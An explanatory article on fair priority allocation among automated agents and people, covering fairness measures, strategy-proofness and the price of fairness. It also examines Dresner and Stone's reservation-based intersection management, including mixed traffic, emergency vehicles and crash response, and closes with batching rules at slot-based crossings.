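# Fair priority allocation for AI agents and people on shared infrastructure

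## The allocation problem and how fairness is measured

Priority allocation is the problem of deciding who goes first when several parties want the same limited resource at once. Traffic engineers, economists and computer scientists have worked on it for decades, mostly for queues of people, cars and computing jobs. Many of those queues now include agents, which are programs that act for a person or an organisation. An automated car's driver program requests a path through an intersection for its passenger, and a language model working on a long task may send hundreds of queries to a server that people are also using.

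Every allocation problem has much the same parts. A coordinator, which can be a program or an organization, decides whom to serve next. Participants send it requests to use the resource, along with whatever information it requires, and it uses a priority rule to order the requests. On a road, the resource might be the area where two streets meet, and the coordinator a roadside computer that receives each car's lane, speed and expected arrival time and reserves a path for it. In computing, the resource might be time on a server that runs a language model, and the coordinator the scheduler that picks the next query to process.

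The most familiar rule is first come, first served. It requires no judgement about whose need is greater, and it protects people from starvation, or waiting without limit while others keep going ahead. Other rules favour the shortest job, the fullest vehicle or the highest bidder. They can cut waiting a great deal, but they usually leave somebody worse off, and whether the result is fair depends heavily on how one measures fairness.

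### Three cars and a bus

In this example, a crossing handles one vehicle at a time. Each vehicle takes 2 seconds to cross, and switching from one road to the other takes another 3 seconds. The first vehicle crosses without a switching delay, whichever road it is on. Cars carrying one person each arrive from the east at seconds 0, 2 and 3, and a bus carrying 40 people arrives from the north at second 1. Cars in the same lane cannot overtake.

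Delay here means the extra time a participant spends because others share the resource. If the vehicles cross in order of arrival, car 1 crosses at once and clears the junction at second 2. Switching takes until second 5, so the bus is delayed 4 seconds. The bus clears at second 7, the crossing switches back by second 10, and car 2 enters after a delay of 8 seconds. Car 3 enters at second 12, after a delay of 9 seconds. The total delay is 21 vehicle-seconds, or 177 person-seconds when the bus's delay is counted for each of the 40 people on board.

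If the coordinator sends all the cars first, it switches only once. Car 3 waits 1 second and the bus waits 8. If it sends the bus first, it needs notice at second 0 that a bus is one second away, and it must hold the crossing empty until the bus arrives. The bus then doesn't wait, and the cars wait 6, 6 and 7 seconds.

| | Arrival order | All cars first | Bus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of car 1 (s) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
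| Delay of the bus (s) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Delay of car 2 (s) | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Delay of car 3 (s) | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Total, vehicle-seconds | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Total, person-seconds | 177 | 321 | 19 |
| Longest delay (s) | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Order reversals | 0 | 2 | 1 |

An order reversal occurs when a later arrival crosses before an earlier one, so crossing in arrival order produces none. Sending the cars first gives the least delay per vehicle, while sending the bus first gives the least delay per person and minimizes the longest wait. A fourth order, with the bus between cars 2 and 3, causes 15 vehicle-seconds and 249 person-seconds of delay and isn't the best on any measure.

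### Measures based on delay and order

Write $d_i$ for the delay of participant $i$ and $n$ for the number of participants. The average delay is $\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i$, and the maximum delay is $\max_i d_i$. Many traffic studies add the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality borrowed from work on incomes:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |d_i - d_j|}{2n^2 \bar d}$$

It is 0 when everybody waits equally long and approaches 1 when one participant out of many does all the waiting.

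Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *FairSCOSCA*, link each measure to a school of thought: the Gini coefficient to egalitarianism, maximum delay to John Rawls's concern for the worst off, total travel time to utilitarianism, and average delay to the economist John Harsanyi. They also say the literature has no agreed definition of fairness. *C-EQ-ALINEA* (2026), a study of metering traffic onto motorways, leaves total travel time off its list of fairness measures and adds an "Aristotelian" measure, which is average delay weighted by the demand at each on-ramp.

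The choice of measure can change which controller looks better. Riehl and colleagues simulated five junctions in the German city of Esslingen with two variants of a standard signal controller. The variant that included the waiting time accumulated on the opposing road when calculating green time had the lower average delay, 114 seconds against 129. The variant that cut a green short for a vehicle that had just met a red had the lower maximum delay, 808 seconds against 852. The maximum varied by some 200 to 300 seconds between runs, so that second ranking is weak evidence. Total travel time can also mislead. Max-Pressure, a controller based on queue lengths, had a longer average delay than the variant with shortened greens, but its total travel time was slightly lower because it let through fewer vehicles, about 10,400 against 12,200.

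Order reversals capture something else, respect for the queue, and here too the counting varies. Ghori, Adil and colleagues (2025), in *Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows*, subtract each vehicle's crossing position from its arrival position and count every vehicle for which the result is not zero. On that count, sending all the cars first produces three reversals, because the bus drops two places and cars 2 and 3 gain one each, although only two pairs changed places. *Platoon Forming Algorithms for Intelligent Street Intersections* (2019) uses a share instead:

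$$F = \frac{E[N_{\text{ahead}}]}{E[N_{\text{total}}]}$$

$N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of cars that an arriving car finds at the junction, and $N_{\text{ahead}}$ is the number of those that cross before it. In the simulations, low average delay tended to go with low $F$.

These order measures don't reflect how much delay a reversal adds or saves. Compared with arrival order, the single reversal that puts the bus first adds 2 seconds to the cars' combined delay and saves the bus passengers 160 person-seconds.

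### Measures based on utility

Economists usually define fairness over utility, a number that is higher the better off a participant is. Longer delays make participants worse off, so delay must be converted to utility. Suppose a vehicle's utility is 10 minus its delay in seconds. Serving vehicles in arrival order gives car 1, the bus, car 2 and car 3 utilities of 10, 6, 2 and 1, respectively. Sending the cars first gives 10, 2, 10 and 9, and sending the bus first gives 4, 10, 4 and 3.

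Max-min fairness selects the allocation $x$ that makes the worst-off participant as well off as possible, $\max_x \min_i u_i(x)$, then does the same for the second worst off, and so on. Among the possible orders, it selects the one that puts the bus first, where the lowest utility is 3.

Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, $\max_x \sum_i \log u_i(x)$, which is the same as maximising their product. The products are 120 for arrival order, 1,800 for cars first and 480 for bus first, so cars first wins. The logarithm makes relative changes count: doubling a small utility is worth as much as doubling a large one. Where the set of possible utilities is convex (any blend of two possible outcomes is also possible), Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, give an equivalent test. No move away from the proportionally fair allocation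 $u^*$ may produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses:

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i - u_i^*}{u_i^*} \le 0$$

Four vehicles in a fixed order fail that condition because no vehicle can cross half first. A coordinator that is allowed to draw lots can avoid this problem. With the utilities above, the proportionally fair lottery sends the bus first about one time in five and the cars first otherwise.

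These criteria all belong to the α-fairness family, which maximises $\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$. Glazner and Leshem (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* that α = 0 gives the plain total, α = 1 gives proportional fairness (where the formula becomes a sum of logarithms), and max-min fairness is the limit as α grows without bound. At the crossing, cars still go first at α = 2, but the bus goes first at α = 3.

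Researchers disagree about whether different people's utilities can be added up. Cao and colleagues allow it where the unit has a meaning of its own, such as an airline's minutes of delay. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) holds that people's private urgency has no common scale, so it prefers the product of each person's gains, measured from a common fallback. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten does not change which allocation is best under this product, so people gain nothing by exaggerating the scale of their utilities.

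An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have somebody else's share, so $u_i(x_i) \ge u_i(x_j)$ for every pair $i$ and $j$. This criterion works well for dividing a cake but badly for ordering a queue. No order of these four vehicles is envy-free. In arrival order, car 2 would prefer the bus's turn; in cars-first order, the bus would prefer car 2's; and in bus-first order, car 1 would prefer the bus's.

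### Strategy-proofness

A rule can be fair on paper and still fail because participants misreport. The bus-first order rests on a claim of 40 passengers, and if the coordinator simply believes such claims, a driver program does well to claim 40 for a car with one. A rule $f$ is strategy-proof if no participant ever gains by misreporting its needs. With $r_i$ for the true needs of participant $i$, $r'_i$ for any other report it could make and $r_{-i}$ for whatever the others report, the condition is

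$$u_i(f(r_i, r_{-i})) \ge u_i(f(r'_i, r_{-i}))$$

First come, first served gives users no reason to misstate their urgency, because it doesn't take urgency into account. A program that can choose when to send its request may still gain by sending it early.

Strategy-proofness is hard to combine with other desirable properties. Elokda and colleagues restate a 1980 theorem by the economist Aanund Hylland, which covers one-off decisions with at least three possible outcomes and no restriction on people's preferences. Under these conditions, a strategy-proof rule that never picks an outcome that could be improved for someone at nobody's expense must be a random dictatorship, which carries out the favourite outcome of a randomly drawn participant and lets a second randomly drawn participant settle any ties. For a fast lane with limited space, that amounts to admitting cars by lot. The theorem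 does not cover rules that charge money, or rules that run over many rounds, such as those using karma, a credit that participants earn by yielding.

### The price of fairness

Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced the price of fairness in 2011 as the relative loss in total utility from choosing a fair allocation. If $S$ is the highest total utility possible and $F$ the total under the fair allocation,

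$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{S - F}{S}$$

When the total is something to minimize, such as waiting time, it is convenient to divide the total under the fair solution by the lowest possible total. *Fair Algorithm Design* (Niu, Totschnig and Vetta, 2022) uses this ratio for scheduling jobs on a computer. For arrival order at the crossing, the ratio is 21/9, or about 2.3, which means 133% more waiting than under the order that minimizes it. In person-seconds, the ratio is 177/19, or about 9.3.

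The difference between the two forms matters quite a lot for a single crossing, though Niu and colleagues regard it as insignificant for their purposes. If utility is 10 minus delay, the price of arrival order is (31 − 19)/31, or 39%. If utility is 20 minus delay, the price falls to 17%, even though the delays are the same. The cost ratio has no such arbitrary zero, so it is the safer measure for delays.

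Cao and colleagues prove that when two participants could each do equally well if given everything, proportional fairness loses at most 6.7% of total utility, down from an earlier bound of 8.6%. The worst-case loss approaches 100% as the number of participants grows, and it is largest when one participant could gain far more than all the rest. Glazner and Leshem find much smaller losses in typical cases. If everyone's utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, and very high values are rare enough, the price of max-min fairness shrinks to zero as the numbers of participants and resources grow together. A road crossing does not meet those conditions, because the time needed to serve a vehicle depends on which road the previous one came from.

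Simulation gives a more direct figure for crossings. Ghori and colleagues simulated a crossing without signals, with 0.9 vehicles arriving per second on each road and control starting 80 metres out. Penalising order reversals cut them from 572 to 261, so nearly half remained, and raised total delay by 7.7%, from 305 to 328 seconds.

Allowing a little unfairness can also greatly reduce total completion time. Niu and colleagues treat a random order as the fair one, because it ignores job size. If nine 1-second jobs and one 100-second job are waiting for one processor, a random order gives an expected total completion time of 599.5 seconds, against 154 if the short jobs go first. With the short jobs first, the long job finishes only about 4% later than it would on average under the random order. More generally, if no job may end up more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ worse off than under the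 random order, some schedule keeps the total within a factor of $1/(4\varepsilon)$ of the least possible. With perfect fairness, the factor can grow in proportion to the number of jobs.

### What to count

All of these measures need a list of participants, and choosing who is on it is already a decision about fairness. When vehicles are counted, the Gini coefficient of delay at the crossing is 0.28 for bus first, 0.37 for arrival order and 0.69 for cars first. When people are counted, it is 0.93 for bus first, 0.07 for arrival order and just under 0.07 for cars first, which reverses the ranking. Some traffic-signal systems therefore weight a vehicle by the number of passengers on board. The example also shows a weakness of the coefficient, which is worst for bus first when people are counted, even though 40 of the 43 people do not wait at all.

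Air traffic control faces the same choice when it divides delay among flights bound for a crowded airport. *Flight and passenger efficiency-fairness trade-off for ATFM delay assignment* compares counting flights with counting passengers and finds that one side can sometimes gain without the other losing. It recommends taking passengers into account but identifies missing data as an obstacle.

On computer networks the coordinator often cannot see people, only connections or accounts, and one person can easily create many of either. The internet's standard way of sharing capacity gives roughly equal rates to competing connections, or flows. Briscoe (2006), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, argued that this divides the wrong thing between the wrong parties, and in a later talk he asked how many flows an application may fairly open. A further draft of his noted that file-sharing programs commonly kept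 around 100 connections active, while a web application kept a couple. If all these connections shared one bottleneck, the file-sharer would take about 98% of its capacity. In the draft, the connections ran over different paths, so the share on any one link would be smaller, and Topolski (2008), in *A coment on "draft-briscoe-tsvwg-relax-fairness-00" re file-sharing*, argued that the draft overstated the problem. Defenders of equal flow rates consider them a reasonable rough goal for ordinary traffic. Equal shares per account are harder to accept on a shared server, where one person can run fifty agents under fifty names.

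Briscoe proposed sharing out the cost that each user's actions impose on others. At the crossing, when vehicles cross in arrival order, the cars wait a total of 17 seconds with the bus present and would wait 1 second without it. The bus therefore adds 16 seconds to the cars' total wait, or 0.4 seconds per person it carries. No other vehicle imposes as much total delay on the rest.

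## Reserving a path through an automated intersection

The example crossing held one vehicle at a time, but a real junction has room for several, as long as no two need the same patch of road at the same moment. Traffic lights leave much of that room empty because they stop whole streams of cars to keep them apart from others. In *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004), Dresner and Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed that automated cars instead reserve a path across before they arrive. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008) gives their full design, which covers turning cars, human drivers, ambulances and crashes. They tested all of it in simulation, and many later schemes build on it.

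### How a car gets a reservation

Each junction has a coordinator, which Dresner and Stone call an intersection manager. Each car has a driver program that steers it and chooses its own approach to the junction. Some way before the junction, the driver program sends the coordinator a request. In the full version, a request has 15 fields. One is an identification number for the vehicle, which reduces privacy. Four describe the plan: arrival time, arrival lane, arrival speed and direction of turn. Nine describe the car, including its size, its wheel positions and how hard it can brake, accelerate and steer. The last is a flag for emergency vehicles. No field covers the number of people on board or the urgency of the trip, so a bus with 40 passengers gets the same priority as a car with one.

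The coordinator divides the junction into a grid of n × n square tiles and keeps a record of which car holds which tile at which time. When a request comes in, it does the following:

1. It places a virtual copy of the car at the edge of the junction, at the time and speed in the request.
2. It moves the copy forward in small time steps and notes which tiles the car covers at each step.
3. If another car already holds one of those tiles at that time, the attempt fails.
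4. If the copy reaches the far side without a conflict, the coordinator reserves all the tiles for the times needed and sends a confirmation.

The coordinator makes at most two attempts per request. In the first, the virtual car accelerates as fast as it can to its top speed. In the second, it holds a constant speed, but the coordinator skips this attempt for cars arriving at less than 10 metres per second because they would occupy the tiles for too long. If no attempt succeeds, the coordinator sends a rejection.

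A car may not enter the intersection without a confirmation, which tells the driver program when to arrive, how early or late it may be, and how to accelerate on the way through. A driver program must cancel if it finds it can't arrive on time. If it could arrive sooner, it may request a better slot without giving up the one it has. Lost messages cause only delays, because a car doesn't act as if it has a reservation until the confirmation arrives, while the coordinator treats every confirmation it sends as received.

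Cars never arrive exactly on schedule, so the coordinator adds safety buffers. It treats each car as slightly larger than it is, which mainly guards against sideways errors. It also keeps each tile free for a short time before and after the car is due, which protects a longer stretch of road at higher speeds. The outermost tiles get a longer time buffer, so a fast car doesn't leave the junction right behind a slow one.

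These buffers largely determine how much traffic the junction can handle. Dresner's thesis from this work, *Autonomous Intersection Management* (2009), used half a metre around the car, a quarter of a second on inner tiles and two seconds on outer ones. With those settings, a simulated junction with one lane in each direction could handle at most about 0.18 cars per second per lane, or roughly 650 an hour. Dresner calls the settings somewhat arbitrary and warns against comparing the figure directly with real roads.

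### Who goes first after a rejection

A car whose request fails slows down and tries again. Two rules govern those retries, and both change who goes first.

One is a waiting time. If the coordinator rejects a request at time $t$ from a car due at time $t_a$, it ignores further requests from that car until

$$t + \min\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{t_a - t}{2}\right)$$

A car six seconds away must wait half a second before it can request a path again. A car 0.4 seconds away must wait 0.2 seconds, and a car standing at the line can request again at once. Dresner and Stone introduced the rule to save the coordinator from running pointless simulations, but they point out that it favours cars that will enter sooner.

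The other rule deals with a blockage that appeared in early simulations. When the car at the head of a lane can't get a slot, it slows down. The cars behind it expect to speed up again soon, so they book the tiles that the lead car needs. They can't use those bookings while they are stuck behind it, and they eventually cancel, but the cycle can repeat many times.

The obvious remedy is to serve each lane strictly from the front. The coordinator cannot see where cars are, though, so it estimates each car's distance from its request as

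$$d = v_a (t_a - t)$$

where $v_a$ is the arrival speed. Each lane has a distance limit, which starts at infinity. When a request fails in simulation, the limit drops to that car's distance, and the coordinator refuses anything from farther back in the lane without simulating it. The limit disappears once a request from the lane succeeds. For example, a slow car due in 4 seconds at 5 metres per second has an estimated distance of 20 metres. If its request fails, a car behind it that plans to arrive in 5 seconds at 10 metres per second, an estimated 50 metres away, can't book anything until a car within the limit has obtained a slot.

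"First come, first served" describes this system only loosely. It favours cars near the junction over cars that asked earlier from farther away. It roughly preserves the queue within a lane, but no rule keeps cars in different lanes in order of arrival. Cars on a busy road can keep reserving paths while a car on a side street is repeatedly rejected, so starvation remains possible, even though avoiding it is one of the design's stated aims.

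Dresner and Stone hold that cars have no reason to misreport their arrival time and speed. That is true for requests that succeed, since a car can't use a slot at a time it can't make, but it is less clear for requests that fail. Under the current rule, a driver program could send a request that names a lane it isn't in and claims to be at the line already. At a busy moment the coordinator would reject the request and set that lane's limit to zero, and every car there would have to stop before it could book. The sender could then request its own slot immediately. The design assumes signed messages, which would help trace the sender. The simulations used only driver programs that followed the protocol honestly.

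### Delay in simulation

In the 2004 simulations, cars drove straight ahead and kept a constant speed inside the junction. One car arrived every five seconds on average across all four directions, and each run covered about five and a half hours of traffic. Dresner and Stone found that reservations cut the average delay to 0.016–0.031 seconds, compared with 5.4–5.8 seconds for a traffic light with a 20-second cycle, depending on the number of lanes. The longest delay fell from about 15.5 seconds to less than 2. An overpass would have had zero delay, since cars on it never have to slow down for crossing traffic.

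They describe this as two to three hundred times better than a traffic light. The ratio is large mainly because the delay under reservations is close to zero, and each car saves between five and six seconds. The gain in capacity may be more important. In the heaviest traffic tested, lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds were all overloaded, while a reservation system with only four tiles still added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip.

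Much of the delay at a fixed light is unavoidable. If the cycle lasts $P$ seconds and a lane has green for a fraction $\alpha$ of it, a lone car meets a red with probability $1-\alpha$ and then waits half the red on average. Its expected delay is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2 P$$

For a 20-second cycle that is half green, this comes to 2.5 seconds, before counting the time lost in braking and speeding up again.

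A finer grid doesn't always reduce delays. With two lanes in each direction, the average delay was 0.109 seconds on a 2 × 2 grid, 0.131 on 3 × 3, 0.043 on 4 × 4 and 0.071 on 5 × 5. The longest delay rose and fell in the same way, between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds. When $n$ is odd, cars going in opposite directions both need the middle row of tiles, although their paths never meet. A single tile for the whole junction worked in light traffic but could fail when traffic was heavy. A car that had slowed down held the tile for longer, which slowed the next car even more, until the reservations became so long that the computer ran out of memory. Allowing cars to accelerate inside the junction fixed this. A finer grid also gives the coordinator more work, which grows with the square of $n$.

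For the full version, Dresner and Stone simulated three lanes in each direction, a 24 × 24 grid and a speed limit of 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with one car in ten turning. They compared delays with those under an ideal controller that accepted every request, with the cars' ability to detect one another switched off so that they drove through each other. Average delay under reservations reached 0.35 seconds at higher traffic levels and was never more than a second above the ideal. Under an imitation stop sign, which granted slots only to cars that had stopped, delay was about three seconds above the ideal even in light traffic.

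These comparisons somewhat favor the reservation system. The lights ran on fixed cycles and did not respond to traffic, and the cars arrived at random, which suits reservations. On a street with coordinated lights, cars travel in bunches and meet one green after another, so a light can cause very little delay. Dresner acknowledges this and says the results are therefore not an authoritative comparison. The finding that reservations come close to the ideal is more reliable than the comparison with lights because it doesn't depend on how good the lights were.

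### Sharing the junction with human drivers

A coordinator that accepts only reservations would never let human drivers cross. Dresner and Stone therefore combined reservations with ordinary signals in a policy called FCFS-Light (FCFS stands for "first come, first served"). The coordinator confirms an automated car's request if the car is due to arrive on green and rejects it if the car is due on yellow. If the car is due on red, the coordinator simulates the crossing as before, but treats every tile that a car with a green or yellow light could use as taken. It doesn't need to know where the human drivers are, because it assumes that there could be one wherever the lights allow. This policy lets automated cars cross on red when there is a gap, which human drivers can't do.

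How often automated cars can cross on red depends on the pattern of the lights. In one pattern, all lanes of one approach turn green together and the four approaches take turns, as at many existing junctions. This leaves so little free space that automated cars facing a red can only turn right. In the other pattern, only one lane has green at a time. Most of the junction stays free for automated cars, but if each approach has three lanes, a driver may have to wait for eleven other lanes to go first.

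The simulations again used three lanes per approach, and each data point covered an hour of traffic. Simulated human drivers stayed two seconds behind the car in front and stopped for yellow and red lights whenever they could. When half the drivers were human and all lanes of an approach turned green together, automated cars had slightly shorter delays than people, and people waited no longer than at an ordinary light. People may gain a little, because some automated cars ahead of them leave on red.

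With 5% human drivers and one lane green at a time, the average delay fell sharply, and the junction could handle far more traffic. But human drivers waited much longer than the average car, and in lighter traffic they waited longer than at an ordinary light. In heavy traffic they waited less than at an ordinary light, because the ordinary light was overloaded.

Dresner and Stone's formula for a lone car gives a rough size for the penalty. Suppose the cycle is 60 seconds, ignoring the gaps between greens. If the four approaches take turns, each lane has green for a quarter of the cycle, and the expected delay is about 17 seconds. If twelve lanes take turns, the expected delay is about 25 seconds, and the longest possible wait rises from 45 seconds to 55. These numbers are illustrative, not simulation results. The penalty hardly depends on traffic because the person has to wait for the cycle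 to come round even when no one else is there.

Dresner and Stone argue that the benefit to the other 95% or 99% of vehicles far outweighs the extra delay for human drivers, and in terms of total delay they are surely right. With 5% human drivers, there are 19 automated cars for every person driving. In the illustration above, a saving of less than half a second per automated car would make up for the 8 extra seconds that each person waits. The average delay in the simulation fell by much more than that.

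Total delay is only one possible measure, though, and it is the one most favourable to the reservation system. A max-min rule gives priority to the worst-off participant, so in light traffic it would favour the ordinary light. Human drivers also lose at every junction of this kind, and automated cars never take a turn at waiting. In a queue with a fixed order, by contrast, somebody who waits today may go first tomorrow. At the illustrative rate, ten such junctions on a commute would add more than 80 seconds each way.

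It also matters who the last human drivers are. Dresner and Stone mention people who enjoy driving and people who take out a classic car for fun, but many others might still be driving because they can't afford an automated car. The same lights would have to serve cyclists and pedestrians, who can't avoid the penalty by buying a different car.

Dresner and Stone see the gap in delay partly as an advantage, because it gives drivers another reason to switch. They also argue that nobody would have a reason to oppose introducing the system, since human drivers lose nothing at first. That is true while human drivers are still numerous. But the lane-by-lane pattern begins only once they are a small minority, and their acceptance of the early stage does little to justify imposing the later one.

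The trade-off may not be necessary. The lane-by-lane pattern gives green to all twelve lanes in turn, whether or not anyone is waiting. If a car arrives every two seconds and 5% of drivers are human, a human driver arrives only about once every 40 seconds, so most of the greens serve nobody. A light that detected a waiting human driver and turned green for that lane could cut the penalty and still leave the junction free most of the time. Dresner and Stone suggest something like this but did not test it. Dresner later built a coordinator that picks its policy based on the requests it receives, so it can change pattern when human drivers become scarce. It was designed to reduce average delay and does not address who bears the delay that remains.

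### Emergency vehicles

Ambulances, fire engines and police cars get a stronger form of priority. Under a policy called FCFS-Emerg, whenever an emergency vehicle is approaching, the coordinator grants reservations only to vehicles in the same lane. The cars ahead of the emergency vehicle get priority too, because otherwise it could get stuck behind cars that are not allowed to move.

Dresner and Stone simulated 100 hours of traffic at each traffic level, with one vehicle in a thousand on an emergency run. Emergency vehicles had shorter average delays than other traffic at every level, and the difference grew as traffic increased. They say the policy does not significantly delay other vehicles, which is plausible because even at five vehicles a second, an emergency vehicle would appear only about every 200 seconds. However, their graph compares emergency vehicles with all vehicles under the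 same policy, so it does not show how long other vehicles would have been delayed without that policy.

The policy depends on one flag in the request. Any car could set that flag, so a real system would need a cryptographic check to prevent false claims. Dresner and Stone leave that check to others.

### When a car stops in the middle

Reservations save time by sending cars past each other at close range. A planned near miss looks like an imminent collision to a car's sensors, so the driver program ignores other vehicles while the car is inside the junction. This works as long as every car keeps to its reservation, but if one has a burst tyre or failed brakes, the others do not stop for it.

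Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* and again in their longer article, simulated crashes at an automated intersection. They picked a random point in the junction and made the first car to reach that point's horizontal or vertical coordinate stop dead. Any car that touched a crashed car also crashed and stopped. They tracked the crashes for the next 60 seconds. The runs with only automated cars had heavy traffic: 5 vehicles a second at a junction with three lanes per direction and 10 at one with six. The runs with 5% human drivers had a third as much traffic.

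The coordinator can respond by granting no more reservations and by broadcasting an emergency-stop message. The message tells cars that have not yet entered to stay out if they can, even if they hold a reservation, and tells cars inside to start watching for collisions again. The coordinator can't simply withdraw reservations, because it can't be sure that a car has received the withdrawal. Dresner and Stone first considered having every car brake at once, but decided this would be more dangerous, because cars that would otherwise have cleared the junction would stop in the way of others. Instead, a driver program brakes inside the junction only if it predicts that the car will hit something.

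The table gives the average number of vehicles that crashed, including the one that Dresner and Stone stopped on purpose.

| Response of the coordinator | 3 lanes, all automated | 6 lanes, all automated | 3 lanes, 5% human | 6 lanes, 5% human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| Grants no more reservations | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| Also warns cars; 60% receive the message | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
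| Also warns cars; all receive the message | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

If the coordinator doesn't react, cars drive into the wreckage until it fills the junction and sticks out into the approach roads. With six lanes, cars were still crashing a minute later. Refusing new requests provides most of the benefit, and in the six-lane case it cut the number of cars that crashed by a factor of 28. The runs with human drivers had fewer crashes, which Dresner and Stone attribute to wider margins and to drivers watching the road. The lighter traffic must also have helped.

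These results assume that the coordinator detects the crash instantly. When Dresner and Stone delayed detection, each second of delay did about as much harm as 20% of cars missing the warning. With a five-second delay, the warning had almost no benefit.

They argue for the system's safety by supposing that a crash today involves just one vehicle and that a crash at an automated junction involves 3.23, the worst average among the runs in which the coordinator reacts at all. The new system would still be safer if it cut the number of crashes by 70%, and a report for the US Federal Highway Administration blamed over 95% of crashes on driver error. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that automated drivers would remove nearly all of those errors and add few of their own. The simulation couldn't test that assumption, because it made a car fail on purpose and measured only what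 followed.

### From simulation to public roads

Dresner acknowledges other simplifications in the simulator. Its cars had perfect grip and could accelerate equally hard at any speed. It could add sensor errors, but he had not studied their effect on safety or delay. It had no pedestrians or driveways, and he had not compared the system extensively with realistic human drivers. He expected such details to change the numbers but not the overall conclusion. That seems reasonable for average delay among automated cars, but much less so for the human penalty. The simulated people stopped at every red light they could. Real people may be less patient when they wait most of a minute at a red light while driverless cars drive through the same signal. A model of one junction also cannot capture the effects on drivers' choice of route, which *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) points out can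 make congestion worse overall.

Later researchers have mostly treated mixed traffic as the normal case, and their systems differ in who has to adapt. Tzortzoglou, Beaver and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Coexistence of Autonomous Vehicles with Human-Driven Traffic*, keep the traffic light for everyone. Their controller sets the signal according to how many vehicles are in each lane, so human-driven and automated cars count equally towards green time. It also plans the automated cars' speeds to match the signal and tries not to disrupt crossings already scheduled for them, a protection human drivers don't get. They tested it in simulation.

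*Cooperative Maneuvers of Highly Automated Vehicles at Urban Intersections* (2022) also uses simulation, but starts from an hour of traffic, including cyclists and pedestrians, recorded at a German junction. It raises the share of automated cars from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with and without cooperation between them. *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025) combines a model that predicts what human drivers will do with the planning software of real automated cars, for traffic in which people still drive a large share of the cars. Predicting what people will do reserves less of the road than assuming, as Dresner and Stone do, that a person could be anywhere, but safety then depends on how accurate the predictions are.

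*LIDSA* (2026) drops reservations because systems of this kind don't take account of a vehicle's intent or priority. It assigns right of way by reasoning about both, with a rule-based safety check. This would address the problem of a bus counting for no more than a car, but drivers could exaggerate their claims to priority.

Physical tests have been small. Dresner's colleagues had a real automated car cross a real intersection while avoiding simulated cars, so no collision was possible. In *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025), five model cars crossed a miniature junction at no more than half a metre per second. When a person drove one of them, the roadside controller resumed managing the automated cars only after that car had crossed, so the automated cars waited for the human driver. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection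 with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) demonstrates central scheduling with one-tenth-scale cars and describes experimental demonstrations as still limited.

As of late 2026, no junction on a public road appears to run on reservations in ordinary service. The closest examples are a handful of trials in Germany. At a T-junction in Lehr, a suburb of Ulm, lamp posts carry sensors and a nearby computer can coordinate connected cars, according to ERTICO, a European partnership for smart transport. Bosch, one of the companies involved, describes tests there with a pilot installation, in which a computer planned a joint manoeuvre and sent each vehicle its instructions. In Braunschweig, researchers have tested roadside sensing and planning with automated research cars at the Tostmannplatz junction.

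idw's *Automated Vehicles Can Also Cooperate* (2025) reports on a public demonstration at the Lehr site on 9 April 2025, involving two automated vehicles and a lane blocked by a stationary vehicle. paluno's *Demonstration drive for cooperative driving* explains that the oncoming car had the right of way but had to yield so that traffic in the blocked lane could keep moving. A car that gives up its legal priority like this gets nothing in return.

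## Grouping vehicles and limiting how often they are overtaken

Two cars from the same lane can cross a junction close together because they move in the same direction at similar speeds. A car from the crossing road has to leave a larger gap so that it can stop if the car before it fails to clear the junction. A coordinator that serves vehicles in arrival order must leave that larger gap every time consecutive vehicles come from different roads.

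The example crossing shows how much this can cost. Each vehicle takes 2 seconds and each change of road takes another 3, so strict alternation uses 5 seconds per vehicle and handles 720 vehicles an hour. If the coordinator lets $k$ vehicles through from one road and then $k$ from the other, the hourly capacity is

$$\frac{3600\,k}{2k+3}$$

Throughput is about 1,030 vehicles an hour for pairs, 1,380 for groups of five and 1,670 for groups of twenty, and it can never exceed 1,800. Most of the gain comes from the first few vehicles added to a group, but waits keep growing with group size. A car that just misses its road's turn waits 16 seconds with groups of five and 46 seconds with groups of twenty.

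### Arrival order against batches

*Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems* (Tachet, Santi and colleagues, 2016) uses queueing theory to compare the two approaches at a crossing of two single-lane roads with random arrivals. Each car sends the coordinator its earliest possible arrival time, receives a slot, and adjusts its speed to arrive on time. Switching right of way from one road to the other takes about 1.47 seconds, compared with 5 to 8 seconds at a traffic light.

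The FAIR rule grants slots in arrival order. The BATCH rule gathers all requests that fall within a window as long as the delay facing the first car in line. It serves the cars from that car's road first, then those from the other road. In light traffic the delay is close to zero, so each batch holds one car and the rule reduces to arrival order. A cap on the batch size stops a busy road from shutting out a quiet one.

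The table gives the average delay in seconds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Arrivals per second | Fixed-cycle light | FAIR | BATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.5 (5.1) | 1.1 (1.6) | 1.0 (1.1) |
| 0.40 | 10.1 (9.6) | 2.1 (2.7) | 1.6 (1.5) |
| 0.49 | 99.8 (86.6) | 5.1 (5.4) | 2.6 (1.8) |

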